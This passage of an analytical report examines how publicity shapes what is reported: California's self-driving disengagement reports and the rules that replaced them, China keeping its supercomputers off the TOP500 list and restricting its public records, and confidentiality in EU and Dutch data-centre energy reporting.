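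California began publishing a different measure of automated driving well before the federal order. Companies that tested automated vehicles on the state's public roads had to report each year how many miles they had driven and how often a test driver had taken over from the machine, an event the state called a disengagement. Newspapers divided one figure by the other and published rankings of the companies. Lin and colleagues note that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not intend the figures for comparisons between companies.

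California did not require companies to report testing in other states, on private tracks or in simulation. Companies also stopped reporting miles when they moved from testing to a commercial service. A developer could therefore practise difficult manoeuvres in Arizona, bring the finished software to quiet Californian streets, and improve its published record without making any false entries.

The definition also left each company to judge which takeovers qualified. Under the rule, a takeover counted if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the driver to take immediate control. In its first report, which covered the 14 months to November 2015, Google counted 341 disengagements and explained that its cars switched out of automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. In 2018 Apple went from recording every takeover to recording only "important"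 ones, and its count fell from tens of thousands to a few dozen.

Baidu, the Chinese technology company, reported one disengagement for every 206 miles in 2018 and one for every 18,050 miles in 2019. It had also increased its testing about sixfold, and its software may have become much better. But the reports contained too little about routes, traffic and weather to show how much of the change came from easier driving or a stricter definition of disengagement. Developers complained in 2020 that the figures were not a relevant or accurate measure of progress, according to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020).

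Worse, the league tables may have discouraged takeovers. A test driver who takes over at the first doubt makes the road safer but worsens the company's figure. Readers cannot tell from the disengagement reports whether any company pressured its drivers to take over less often. There is also no confidential phase to compare them with, because California planned from the start to make the reports public.

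### Avoiding the reports by calling a system driver assistance

The reporting duty applied only to vehicles that the state classed as autonomous, so a company could also avoid it by disputing that label. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving cars with an employee at the wheel. It had no testing permit and argued that it needed none, since a human had to monitor the cars constantly, as with Tesla's Autopilot. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, then obtained a California permit the following March.

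Tesla largely avoided reporting in California by classifying its system as driver assistance, an argument that had failed for Uber. It held a testing permit but reported no automated miles in the state for most years, while selling customers a product called Full Self-Driving. Its lawyers told the DMV in 2020 that the product was a Level 2 system because the driver remained responsible at all times. In the summer of 2025, Tesla began carrying paying passengers around San Francisco with an employee in the driver's seat, and it treated the technology as driver assistance. In Austin that summer, it began reporting crashes of the same car model as automated-driving crashes.

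There is a good argument for treating Level 2 cars differently from test vehicles. The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to take over often, so a count of takeovers would be a poor measure of failure. A rule that ignored the distinction would also cover millions of privately owned cars with lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control. But a test vehicle has a human watching the road too, so the difference lies in what the company is trying to build, which only the company knows for certain. A company can avoid the rule by describing its ambitions modestly to the regulator while describing them boldly to customers.

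The state has tried to close this gap. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), a draft of its new rules, still excludes driver-assistance systems that need constant monitoring, but it counts a vehicle as autonomous if its maker designed it to reach Level 3 or above. To decide, the department may consult any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the news media. The department kept this list in the final rules, as its *Final Statement of Reasons* confirms. A chief executive's public promise that cars will soon drive unsupervised might therefore count as evidence in classifying them.

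The federal order leaves a milder version of the same incentive. A carmaker must still report serious crashes involving a Level 2 system, but it does not have to report tow-aways or file monthly reports of minor damage.

### What replaced the disengagement reports

On 28 April 2026, California approved new rules that abolished disengagement reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules. The department had considered expanding the reports, but the industry was united in opposing this. Companies argued that the reports mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers, and the department agreed that they had given no meaningful insight into safety.

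Four kinds of report take its place, alongside crash reports that follow the federal order. According to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a company that tests with a driver on board must report hard braking, miles driven and system failures every month. A company that tests without a driver reports immobilisations, when a car gets stuck and needs human help, instead of system failures. Companies in commercial service report quarterly, so the record now includes miles they drive after testing ends. The monthly reports began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

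Miles and hard braking should be the hardest figures to distort, because the car records them automatically. Reporting system failures takes more judgement. A takeover now counts as one only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that stopped the system from driving reliably. If a car fails to slow for a cyclist and its driver brakes in time, one company might call that a malfunction, while another might say that the software was working normally and the driver was being careful. The definition includes degraded performance, so the department could insist that the incident counts, but it would first have to learn of it. The braking report could alert the department, since it would include the incident whether or not the company called it a failure.

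The department also dropped a proposal that companies explain the cause of each hard-braking event, which would have required people to review the incidents one by one. It kept the power to ask about any particular incident.

The DMV's instructions to companies don't specify whether it will publish the new reports. If it does, newspapers will probably publish new rankings of companies by hard braking, which will give companies a reason to choose easier roads. Keeping the reports confidential would remove that incentive, but outsiders would have to rely on the department to tell them whether automated driving in California is getting safer.

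## Chinese supercomputers and Chinese public records

Airports and carmakers that file accident reports worry about newspapers, customers and courts. Chinese supercomputing centres also have to worry that the US government will use their published figures to restrict what American firms sell them. For years China kept its fastest machines out of the best-known international ranking of supercomputers, until one entered in first place in June 2026. Foreign access to Chinese purchase notices and academic work also narrowed in 2023, after American researchers used such records to study which AI chips the Chinese military was buying.

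### How the TOP500 works

The TOP500 ranking began in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The organisers now publish a new edition every June and November. Participation is voluntary, and whoever submits a machine states its maker, location, use, number of processors, memory and speed on a test called Linpack. According to TOP500's call for entries (2026), the organisers check a random sample by asking for direct contact with the site, and they exclude machines assembled only to earn a place.

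Linpack measures how fast a computer solves a large set of simultaneous equations in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation. For n equations with n unknowns, the standard method takes about (2/3)n³ arithmetic operations, and the score is that number divided by the time taken. The operator chooses n, usually the largest that fits in the machine's memory. The rules require 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, and forbid methods that need fewer operations.

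LineShine, the Chinese machine now in first place, solved a system with n = 37,647,359. That takes about 3.6 × 10²² operations, or roughly four and a half hours at its recorded speed of 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations a second).

Operators run the test themselves, but outsiders can compare the score with the processors' theoretical peak speed, so a greatly inflated score would stand out. A centre that fears publicity has little reason to understate its score, because it can stay off the list and lose only prestige.

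### When China stopped submitting

Chinese machines led 11 of the 20 editions from 2010 to 2019, according to *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022), an article by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Reports disagree about when China stopped taking part. The trade news site insideHPC gives 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives about 2021 for the fastest systems, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023.

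Much of the disagreement disappears if the fastest machines are considered separately from the rest. Sunway TaihuLight, at the supercomputing centre in Wuxi, last led the list in 2017, and no other Chinese machine led it until LineShine. Outside experts believe China has had machines capable of at least one exaflop since 2021. The best known are Tianhe-3 and OceanLight, TaihuLight's successor, neither of which has appeared on the list.

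Smaller Chinese machines kept entering the list after 2017. China had 202 machines on it that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*, and 227 by November 2019, according to CDRinfo. China still had the most entries in June 2022, with 173, but that month a Chinese scientist who was not authorised to speak to reporters said submissions had "halted indefinitely", according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*.

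After a country stops submitting machines, its number of entries falls slowly, because an old machine stays on the list until faster ones push it off. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) lists 30 Chinese machines in June 2026, and Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) reports 18 in November. Only 27 new machines entered in November, so at least 12 of the 27 that left were Chinese, although China had held only 6% of the places. Such losses are typical when a group of machines is ageing and few new ones are added.

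| Year | American restrictions | China's position on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Blacklisting of the defence university and three centres linked to the Tianhe machines | Tianhe-2 in first place |
| 2017 | | TaihuLight in first place; 202 machines |
| 2019 | Blacklisting of the manufacturer Sugon, several affiliates and the Jiangnan institute in Wuxi | 227 machines (November) |
| 2021 | Blacklisting of seven more bodies, including the Wuxi and Shenzhen centres | New exaflop machines absent |
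| 2022 | Limits on sales of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips | 173 machines (June) |
| 2023 | Blacklisting of the manufacturer Inspur | 134 machines (June) |
| 2024 | | 63 machines (November) |
| 2026 | | LineShine in first place; 30 machines (June), then 18 (November) |

The restrictions could have reduced the number of Chinese entries by making operators afraid of attention, or by making new machines harder to build, since American companies need a licence to sell to a blacklisted organisation. Only the first effect is reporting reactivity. Hsiao notes in *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions* that the fall from 134 machines coincided with the blacklisting of Inspur, which suggests that supply mattered too. Difficulty in building machines cannot explain the absence of OceanLight and Tianhe-3, which were already running.

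### What Chinese researchers told Jack Dongarra

Much of what outsiders know about the motives comes from Jack Dongarra, a University of Tennessee computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500 and often visits China. According to Tom's Hardware, he told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that Chinese colleagues had said they were not allowed to submit their machines. He also said, "The Chinese have machines that are faster."

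Dongarra did not name these colleagues, and his explanations for the ban are his own guesses. In 2022 he told VOA that the processors might be designed in China but made by TSMC in Taiwan, and that publishing the results might lead the United States to stop TSMC from making them. After a workshop in Beijing in 2023, he suggested that having the world's fastest computer might provoke further limits on technology sales to China, according to Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party tabloid, made a similar argument publicly in June 2022, saying that companies that did well on the list risked being blacklisted.

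The history gives that fear some basis. The United States blacklisted the university behind Tianhe-2 while that machine led the TOP500, and blacklisted TaihuLight's centre in Wuxi four years after TaihuLight last led. But the reasons given were military. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) cited work for China's armed forces and weapons programmes, and did not mention rankings. American officials could have learned of such large machines without the TOP500, and keeping OceanLight off the TOP500 did not prevent the Wuxi centre's blacklisting in 2021.

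China disclosed information about the machines selectively. Researchers described work done on OceanLight and Tianhe-3 in papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing. The papers showed what the machines could do for science and gave Dongarra and others a general idea of how they were built, but the official speed and other details requested for the TOP500 remained undisclosed.

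China's own Top 100 list also omitted these machines, insideHPC reported. One edition described its leading machine only as a "supercomputing center host system". Foreigners can read that list too, so the omission fits a general fear of publicity better than a quarrel with the TOP500's organisers. The Chinese government presumably knows how fast its laboratories' machines are. But outsiders cannot measure the effect of publicity, because they cannot compare what the laboratories tell the government with what the laboratories publish.

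The missing machines matter more for their speed than for their number. Dongarra thought in 2023 that three exaflop machines might already be running in China. If each reached one exaflop on Linpack, together they would equal about 15% of the combined speed of the November 2026 list but take up only three of its 500 places. He told the newspaper that the missing machines "alter the historical information that the list conveys" (Chik, *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*).

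### LineShine

On 23 June 2026, LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place, more than 20% ahead of El Capitan, an American machine used to maintain nuclear weapons. Most of the fastest computers rely on graphics processing units (GPUs) for heavy arithmetic, but LineShine uses only general-purpose processors, designed in China, with nearly 14 million cores in total. It came fourth on a second test, which uses less precise arithmetic, closer to that of AI work, with 7.92 exaflops against El Capitan's 16.7.

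After inspecting the machine, Dongarra (2026) detailed its memory, network and power use in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, but noted that the processor's exact model, manufacturer and fabrication process "are not stated". The analyst firm Jon Peddie Research has attributed the chip to Huawei, and Tom's Hardware considers SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, the obvious candidate to have made it, but nobody has confirmed either claim.

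Most American commentators saw the entry as a display of self-sufficiency. Addison Snell, who runs the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that he was surprised by the decision to submit the machine, but not by its speed. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thought China hoped to persuade the world that export controls were useless. Chinese coverage has a similar emphasis. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) stresses that the processors, network, storage and software are all homegrown.

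A more mundane explanation is that LineShine received no government funding, so its designers felt free to submit it. Dongarra was told this in China, according to a report reproduced in World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. It fits his earlier account if the ban applied to state-funded projects. The claim is hard to check, though, and it would be odd for a machine in a national supercomputing centre to have been built without state money. The centre also had less to lose than most, because the United States had blacklisted it in 2021.

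If China had decided to advertise every machine that showed its independence, OceanLight and Tianhe-3 would have been natural candidates for the November 2026 list, since their processors were also designed in China. Yet TOP500 (2026) noted that no other big Chinese system had been reported. Their absence fits the funding explanation. It would also fit the self-sufficiency explanation if Dongarra was right that the older machines' chips came from Taiwan, because listing those machines would then reveal dependence on Taiwan. One new entry is too few to decide between the two explanations.

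The missing name of the chipmaker is easier to interpret. If the chips are wholly domestic, naming their maker would strengthen the display, but it would also give American officials a company to sanction. That risk is real, since Goodrich responded to LineShine's success by calling for stronger controls on the export and manufacture of general-purpose processors for China. The entry therefore looks like selective disclosure, with the speed published and the supplier withheld on the same form.

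### Machines that are absent for other reasons

Many American machines are also missing from the TOP500, although their owners don't risk sanctions. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 systems used for AI from company announcements, TOP500 entries and other public sources. The fastest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 AI chips. It was probably already more powerful than El Capitan but was not on the TOP500.

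Cloud and AI companies have several reasons to stay off the Top500 list. Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit numbers or smaller, so the score is a poor guide to how these machines perform in their actual work. Running the test also takes an expensive system away from paying work for hours, and preparing for it takes longer. Some companies still enter, and Microsoft's Eagle ranked seventh in June 2026. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications, at the University of Illinois, also boycotts the list, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025).

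The list covers a shrinking share of the world's computing. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes the record low of 27 new entries to new hardware going to AI data centres. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity equals more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that five American companies held about 71% of it at the end of 2025.

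The absence of a Chinese AI cluster from the list is therefore weak evidence that anyone is hiding it. Pilz and colleagues thought Chinese owners might have become more secretive, but that this had not reduced their dataset's coverage. They estimated that China had 15% of AI supercomputer performance and the United States had 75%. But the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world total, so even a few large unreported clusters could change those shares. Satellite images of data centres can fill part of the gap.

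### Purchase notices and military AI chips

Outsiders could once learn a good deal about China's military technology from its public records. State-owned defence companies and units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) posted notices online when they wanted to buy equipment and when they awarded contracts. The notices were meant for suppliers, but researchers who read Chinese could collect thousands of them, pick out those for AI equipment, and note the buyer, the seller and sometimes the exact chip model.

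In 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, studied 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. Its June 2022 report, *Silicon Twist*, examined 24 contracts from 2020 that mentioned AI chips. The researchers identified 97 chips, nearly all designed by American companies, mainly Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi. They found no public orders for advanced AI chips designed in China. The sellers were mostly Chinese middlemen, which helped explain how military buyers obtained chips despite American restrictions.

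The sample was small, and secret purchases don't appear in public notices. A unit might have bought Chinese chips for a sensitive project without a public notice, so the records may overstate how much the PLA relied on American designs. But the records were first-hand evidence that anyone with access to the same sites could check.

### Why access narrowed in 2023

In March 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic publications, notified foreign subscribers, including CSET and university libraries across the United States, that it was changing their access. The loss went well beyond military records, and CSET researchers writing in Time listed contracts, patents, conference proceedings, dissertations and statistics among the data cut off. Services that provide information on Chinese companies also began refusing some foreign users.

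In May 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American think-tank reports had alarmed Chinese leaders and partly prompted the restrictions. It mentioned CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, among others. The newspaper cited unnamed sources, so readers cannot judge how close those people were to the decision. The timing is plausible, since *Silicon Twist* had appeared in June 2022 and the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips that August.

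Data-security law is a rival explanation. New Chinese rules on sending data abroad took effect on 1 September 2022 and gave companies six months to make existing transfers comply. CNKI's notices cited the rules and went out just after that period ended. The Chinese internet regulator had opened a security review of CNKI in June 2022, the same month *Silicon Twist* was published, so the report probably came too late to have caused the review. In September 2023 the regulator fined CNKI 50 million yuan for mishandling personal data.

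The breadth of the restrictions also suggests that chip research was not the only cause, since a government worried about military purchases had little reason to withhold statistics or old dissertations. That same spring, China widened its counter-espionage law and police questioned staff at foreign consultancies. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) repeated the newspaper's claim that reports had "rattled China's leadership", but also described the restrictions as part of a larger crackdown on information leaving the country.

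The two explanations are compatible. Think-tank reports could have persuaded officials to enforce the law more strictly, or companies could have cut off foreigners out of caution, as the operators of China's shore stations that receive ship signals seem to have done in 2021. A better test would compare databases that American reports cited with similar ones they did not cite. If both groups closed at the same time, the reports probably mattered less than the law.

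Neither think tank accepted that it had done anything wrong. CSET called the disruption "dismaying" and said it would not be discouraged from its work. Its researchers argued in *Time* that closing the records would harm China, because careful analysts would lose their evidence while those who assumed the worst would carry on. They compared this to the run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American officials made too much of a purchase of aluminium tubes. CNAS argued that less information would raise the risk of miscalculation and even conflict. Both think tanks had an interest in regaining access, but their prediction resembles the unravelling argument, in which a sceptical audience treats silence as bad news, and nuclear-armed rivals are especially sceptical.

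### Should analysts publish findings that may close their sources?

Intelligence agencies routinely keep findings secret to protect their sources. Public researchers face a similar choice when they discover that a government has left revealing information online. If the *Journal* was right, publishing a study of 24 contracts helped close a source that could have supported many more studies.

Researchers could lose years of evidence if publishing from a database makes it more likely to close. To take invented numbers, suppose a database has a 10% chance of closing each year, so that it lasts ten years on average. If publishing from it raises that chance to 30%, the average falls to a little over three years. Much of the loss would fall on people who had no say in the decision to publish, such as historians who use the dissertations or economists who use the statistics.

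Staying silent to protect a source makes it useful only to those with a private audience, such as a government that can act on a confidential briefing. For a public think tank, ten years of unpublished access may be less useful than three years of published findings. Silence also works poorly unless everyone keeps it, because any other researcher who finds the same notices can publish them. If Chinese law would have closed the databases anyway, staying silent would not have preserved access.

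Publication does not always end access. Dongarra spoke publicly about China's unlisted machines in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and his hosts still let him inspect LineShine in 2026. But they chose what to show him, whereas the procurement notices revealed things the buyers had not meant foreigners to see.

Researchers can reduce the risk by copying the records before publishing, reporting totals without naming the site, or waiting until a contract is several years old. Copying preserves existing records but does not secure access to future notices, and waiting can make a finding about fast-changing chips useless for policy. Hiding the source prevents readers from checking the work, which is a serious problem when the finding might justify sanctions. Researchers could instead show the full records to a few independent reviewers and publish only the conclusions, though readers would then have to trust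 the reviewers.

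## Energy use of European data centres

Every year the European Commission collects electricity and water figures from the EU's larger data centres, and it keeps each site's figures confidential. People close to the Commission say it fears that operators would stop reporting if it published their figures. Even with this confidentiality, most operators have not reported. The Netherlands put individual sites' reports online, which is the closest thing to a test of whether publication discourages reporting.

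### The duty and the confidentiality clause

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires reporting from any data centre whose computing equipment has a combined power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Equipment of that size running at full power all year would use about 4.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh), roughly as much as 1,800 Dutch homes.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Operators had to file their first figures by 15 September 2024, and since 2025 they have had to file the previous calendar year's figures by 15 May each year. They must report the site's name, owner, municipality and floor area, its total energy use, the part of that energy that reaches the computing equipment, and its use of water, waste heat and renewable energy.

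The directive requires member states to make operators publish this information, except what trade-secret law protects. But under the regulation, the EU's database publishes only national and EU-wide totals, and Article 5(5) requires the Commission and national governments to keep all information about individual sites confidential. The article also classes this information as commercially sensitive under the EU's laws on access to documents and environmental information, which gives officials a reason to refuse requests for a single site's figures.

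The justification in the regulation's preamble is that the directive protects trade secrets and requires a public database of totals only. That is a reason to withhold trade secrets, but the clause also covers items such as a building's floor area and the month it opened.

### Where the clause came from

Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced the clause's history for the journalism group Investigate Europe. In its December 2023 draft, the Commission said only that it would publish the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identical wording for a new article that made every site's data confidential. The final text of March 2024 included the article almost word for word.

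In its response to the consultation, DIGITALEUROPE (2024) recommended that the Commission and member states delete the reported data within two years to remove the risk of disclosure. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation, which would have prevented anyone from tracking a site over time.

The Commission told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That is partly true, since the first draft already limited publication to totals. The new article added a barrier to freedom-of-information requests, which a resident or reporter might have used to obtain a single site's figures. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they had to keep such data confidential.

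Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could break EU transparency rules. Several thought it breached the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam objected to the clause's breadth and said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. The directive on environmental information that the clause cites lets authorities protect commercial secrets but also tells them to weigh the public interest in each case. If every figure is commercially sensitive by definition, officials have little room to make that judgment. A court would have to settle whether the scholars are right.

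In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that its internal reason for secrecy was that operators might stop reporting, despite their legal duty, if each site's information became public. Even with confidentiality in place, only about 770 data centres, or 36% of those required to report, had done so by April 2026. The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable.

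The Commission's fear could still be right despite the low response, because even fewer operators might have reported if their figures had been public. But confidentiality was not enough to get most of them to file. Some may not have known about the new duty, and others may have seen no sign that anyone would enforce it. In the earlier model of withholding, a heavier penalty for not reporting brings subjects back even when the data are public. A regulator that relies on secrecy instead is assuming that national governments will not impose such a penalty.

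### The Dutch reports

Under a Dutch decree of April 2024, data centre operators reported their figures by entering them on a government website, which made them public. The climate minister then passed the published figures to the European Commission (official gazette, Staatsblad, 2024).

The Council of State, which advises the government on draft laws, warned that this arrangement did not fit the EU's confidentiality clause. It advised the government to clarify which data operators had to supply and which of those the public would see (Raad van State, 2024). The government kept the single channel but exempted confidential business data from it. An operator that did not want the public to see a figure could therefore withhold it from the government too, and in the first round did not have to explain why.

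The number of sites filing reports rose from 80 in 2024 to 104 in 2025, according to *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) by the Uptime Institute, a firm that advises data-centre operators. The newspaper *NRC* examined the 2025 reports and found that 27 of the 104 sites had left crucial fields blank. All but three of the 27 were American-owned, according to Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?*

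*NRC* put the number of Dutch data centres at 160. The Dutch Data Center Association, the industry's trade body, counted 184, and the directory Cloudscene listed 289, some of which may be too small for the duty to apply. The table uses *NRC*'s count, which gives the highest estimate of coverage.

| What the 2025 Dutch reports covered | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Sites that filed a report | 104 of 160 (65%) |
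| Sites that filled in the crucial fields | 77 of 160 (48%) |
| Floor space of the filing sites that gave their energy use | 52% |
| Electricity, compared with government estimates for the sector | Under 25% |

The floor-space figure comes from the Uptime Institute, which found that 27% of the sites that filed reports, with 48% of the floor space, had not given their energy use. On average, these sites were therefore about two and a half times as large as those that had. The last figure is a comparison from *An E.E.D. update* by the Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an internet without fossil fuels. Coverage by number was thus roughly twice as high as coverage by volume, because the sites that gave no figures were mostly large.

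Publication does not seem to have deterred Dutch operators from filing. Even if the Netherlands had 194 eligible sites, as another directory's count suggests, 41% of them filed in 2024 and 54% in 2025, compared with the EU average of 36%. But Dutch operators could comply by filing a nearly empty form, so they had little to lose by filing. If the Commission's fear came true in the Netherlands, it was because operators filed the form but left out their electricity use.

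The blanks also reduced what the Commission received. According to a briefing for the Dutch climate minister, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Beantwoording Kamervragen* (2026), the government had told operators they could leave confidential figures off the form altogether. The EU's total for the Netherlands must therefore have been too low in both years. The briefing contradicts the Green Web Foundation's assumption that operators had still sent the Commission the figures missing from the public files. If they had, their objections to publicity would have affected only the site-level files on the Dutch website.

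### Why operators left fields blank

Swertz (2026), the head of energy statistics at Statistics Netherlands, attributed the low response for 2024 to the lack of a duty to report and to the publication of individual sites' data. The explanation comes from *Digitalisering vs. verduurzaming*, the slides for a talk on 18 May. Swertz knows the sector's data well, but the slide gives no evidence for either cause and no estimate of how much each contributed.

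EU law did impose a duty, so Swertz's point about the lack of one needs some explanation. A month before the talk, the climate minister had answered questions from two members of parliament about the *NRC* story. In her reply, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Klos* (2026), she said that the operators had supplied what the government asked of them, because its website and forms had told them they could leave out confidential data.

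That instruction was out of date, because the EU regulation required operators to supply everything from 2024. According to the ministry's briefing, officials could have corrected the notice in 2025, but wrongly thought they had to change Dutch law first. Because of this mistake, the blanks are weak evidence that operators were defying the regulation, but they are still good evidence that operators disliked publicity. Permission to leave fields out does not explain why operators wanted to, and of the 104 operators' sites, 77 gave their figures despite having the same permission.

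A blank field does not necessarily mean that the number is bad. The argument that a sceptical audience should treat silence as bad news holds only if the subject has the information. Google and Microsoft know how much electricity their own buildings use. A colocation operator, which rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers, may not have separate readings for all the equipment inside. The EU regulation allowed for this by letting colocation operators report on only part of their floor space in the first two rounds.

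The argument also assumes that disclosure does not reveal anything else of value. Google told *NRC* that it withheld the data because of business confidentiality. The concern is reasonable, since a cloud company's rivals could use yearly electricity figures to estimate how quickly a site was filling with servers. It is a weaker reason for also withholding water use, from which an expert could make only a rough guess about a company's computing.

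Operators might also have reasons to withhold both high and low figures. A high figure might annoy neighbours and campaigners, while a low one might draw attention to unused grid capacity. The research group Leitmotiv Digital concluded from the Dutch reports that data centres were running far below capacity, which the Green Web Foundation takes to mean that operators reserve much more power on the grid than they use. A company with a large unused reservation might want to keep that quiet in North Holland, where new applicants wait ten years for a connection. An outsider who sees a blank cannot tell which of these reasons, if either, explains it.

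### Microsoft's disclosure

The Dutch government changed its instructions for the 2026 round. According to the ministry's briefing, operators must now supply every figure and mark the ones they consider confidential. The government publishes the other figures and sends them all to the Commission. The minister told parliament that an empty form no longer counts as compliance. An operator that files one receives a warning letter with a new deadline, and if it misses the deadline, the government starts the process of imposing a penalty. The government will not ask for the figures missing from 2024 and 2025.

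On 14 July 2026 the Netherlands Enterprise Agency, the government body that runs the reporting website, published data showing that Microsoft's site near the village of Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam, used 1.17 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That was about 1% of the country's total, as Dönmez (2026) reported. DutchReview's *1% of the Netherlands’ electricity is used up by Microsoft’s data centre* (2026) called Microsoft the first big American operator to disclose meaningful details. Google declined to disclose the electricity use of either of its two large data centres in the Netherlands. Its spokesperson called such figures "competitively sensitive information that we prefer to keep to ourselves".

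This release seems to conflict with Swertz's statement, in slides from May, that the data would go only to the Commission from this year. Judging by the ministry's briefing, that applies only to figures an operator marks as confidential, while unmarked figures still appear on the Dutch website. Microsoft's figure became public because the company did not mark it as confidential, or did not insist on the marking, while Google's stayed hidden under the same rules.

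The same electricity figure can therefore be public in the Netherlands and confidential in the EU's database. The Dutch government appears to rely on the directive's requirement that operators publish, and to read the EU confidentiality clause as covering only data in the database. The Council of State's doubts about that reading remain, but a company willing to publish has no reason to object.

Press coverage may have changed Microsoft's mind. In January it told *NRC* that its filing met the requirements and balanced transparency with security and confidentiality. By April, when Investigate Europe published its account of the lobbying, Microsoft was promising further steps to increase openness. A new form and the threat of a penalty for leaving it blank explain why the company gave the figure to the government, but not why it let the public see it, since it could have marked the figure as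 confidential. Bad press about non-disclosure does not sway every company, since Google received plenty of it over the same months and did not change its position.

The new form should make the effect of publicity easier to measure. The government now receives each figure even if the operator keeps it confidential, much as American regulators receive carmakers' unredacted crash reports. Officials could count the operators that report their electricity use but mark it confidential, and compare their sites with those whose operators agree to publication. Any rise in filings will be harder to interpret, because the confidentiality option and the threat of a penalty began in the same year.

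Dutchcowboys' *Eén Microsoft-datacenter verbruikt in zijn eentje 1 procent van alle stroom* cites an early public count by the news site RD.nl, which found data for 104 sites but public electricity use for only 44 of them. In the 2025 reports, about 77 sites had given theirs. If the two counts are comparable, making it easy to mark a figure as confidential reduced the number of sites with public electricity figures by about two-fifths, even though Microsoft disclosed more. The counts may not be comparable, because 104 is also the number of sites that filed in 2025 and RD.nl may have mixed data from two years.

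### Germany's missing electricity

Germany has the largest data-centre market in Europe but publishes less about individual sites than the Netherlands, so the Green Web Foundation worked from totals. About 70% of the German companies that should have reported did so, and together they reported using 4.6 TWh of energy in 2023. A report for the German economy ministry estimated that the country's data centres and smaller IT installations used 20 TWh of electricity in 2024. The reporting companies thus seem to account for less than a quarter of the electricity, and the foundation inferred that the 30% that did not report used the rest.

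If that were right, the average company that did not report would use nearly eight times as much electricity as the average company that did. The true multiple is smaller because the estimate is for a later year, when the sector was probably larger, and because it includes server rooms in offices, hospitals and small firms, most of which fall below 500 kilowatts and have no duty to report. The comparison should be with the electricity used in 2023 by sites that the duty covers, which nobody has measured. The table shows how the conclusion changes with that amount.

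| Assumed use by all German sites with a duty to report, 2023 | Share of electricity reported | Average silent company's use, compared with a reporting one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 TWh | 23% | 7.8 times |
| 15 TWh | 31% | 5.3 times |
| 10 TWh | 46% | 2.7 times |
| 6.6 TWh | 70% | The same |

The foundation suspects that the largest users did not report, which holds as long as the covered sites used clearly more than 6.6 TWh. The suspicion would be wrong only if small installations and one year's growth accounted for more than 13 of the 20 TWh, which seems unlikely. The companies that did not report were therefore probably larger than average, but the figures do not show whether they were three or eight times as large.

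Companies that did report may also have used some of the missing electricity. In the first round, operators could leave out their total energy use under the EU regulation if they could not measure it for technical reasons and explained why. A colocation company that reported on half of its floor space would count fully towards the 70%, but only some of its electricity would be included in the 4.6 TWh. Both problems could arise without anyone hiding data.

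The German figures are weak evidence of how publicity affects reporting, because companies could claim confidentiality, as in the Netherlands, and still had to report to the government. If the biggest companies did not report even then, they may have distrusted the promise of confidentiality or seen little risk in ignoring the duty to report.

### Totals from grid connections

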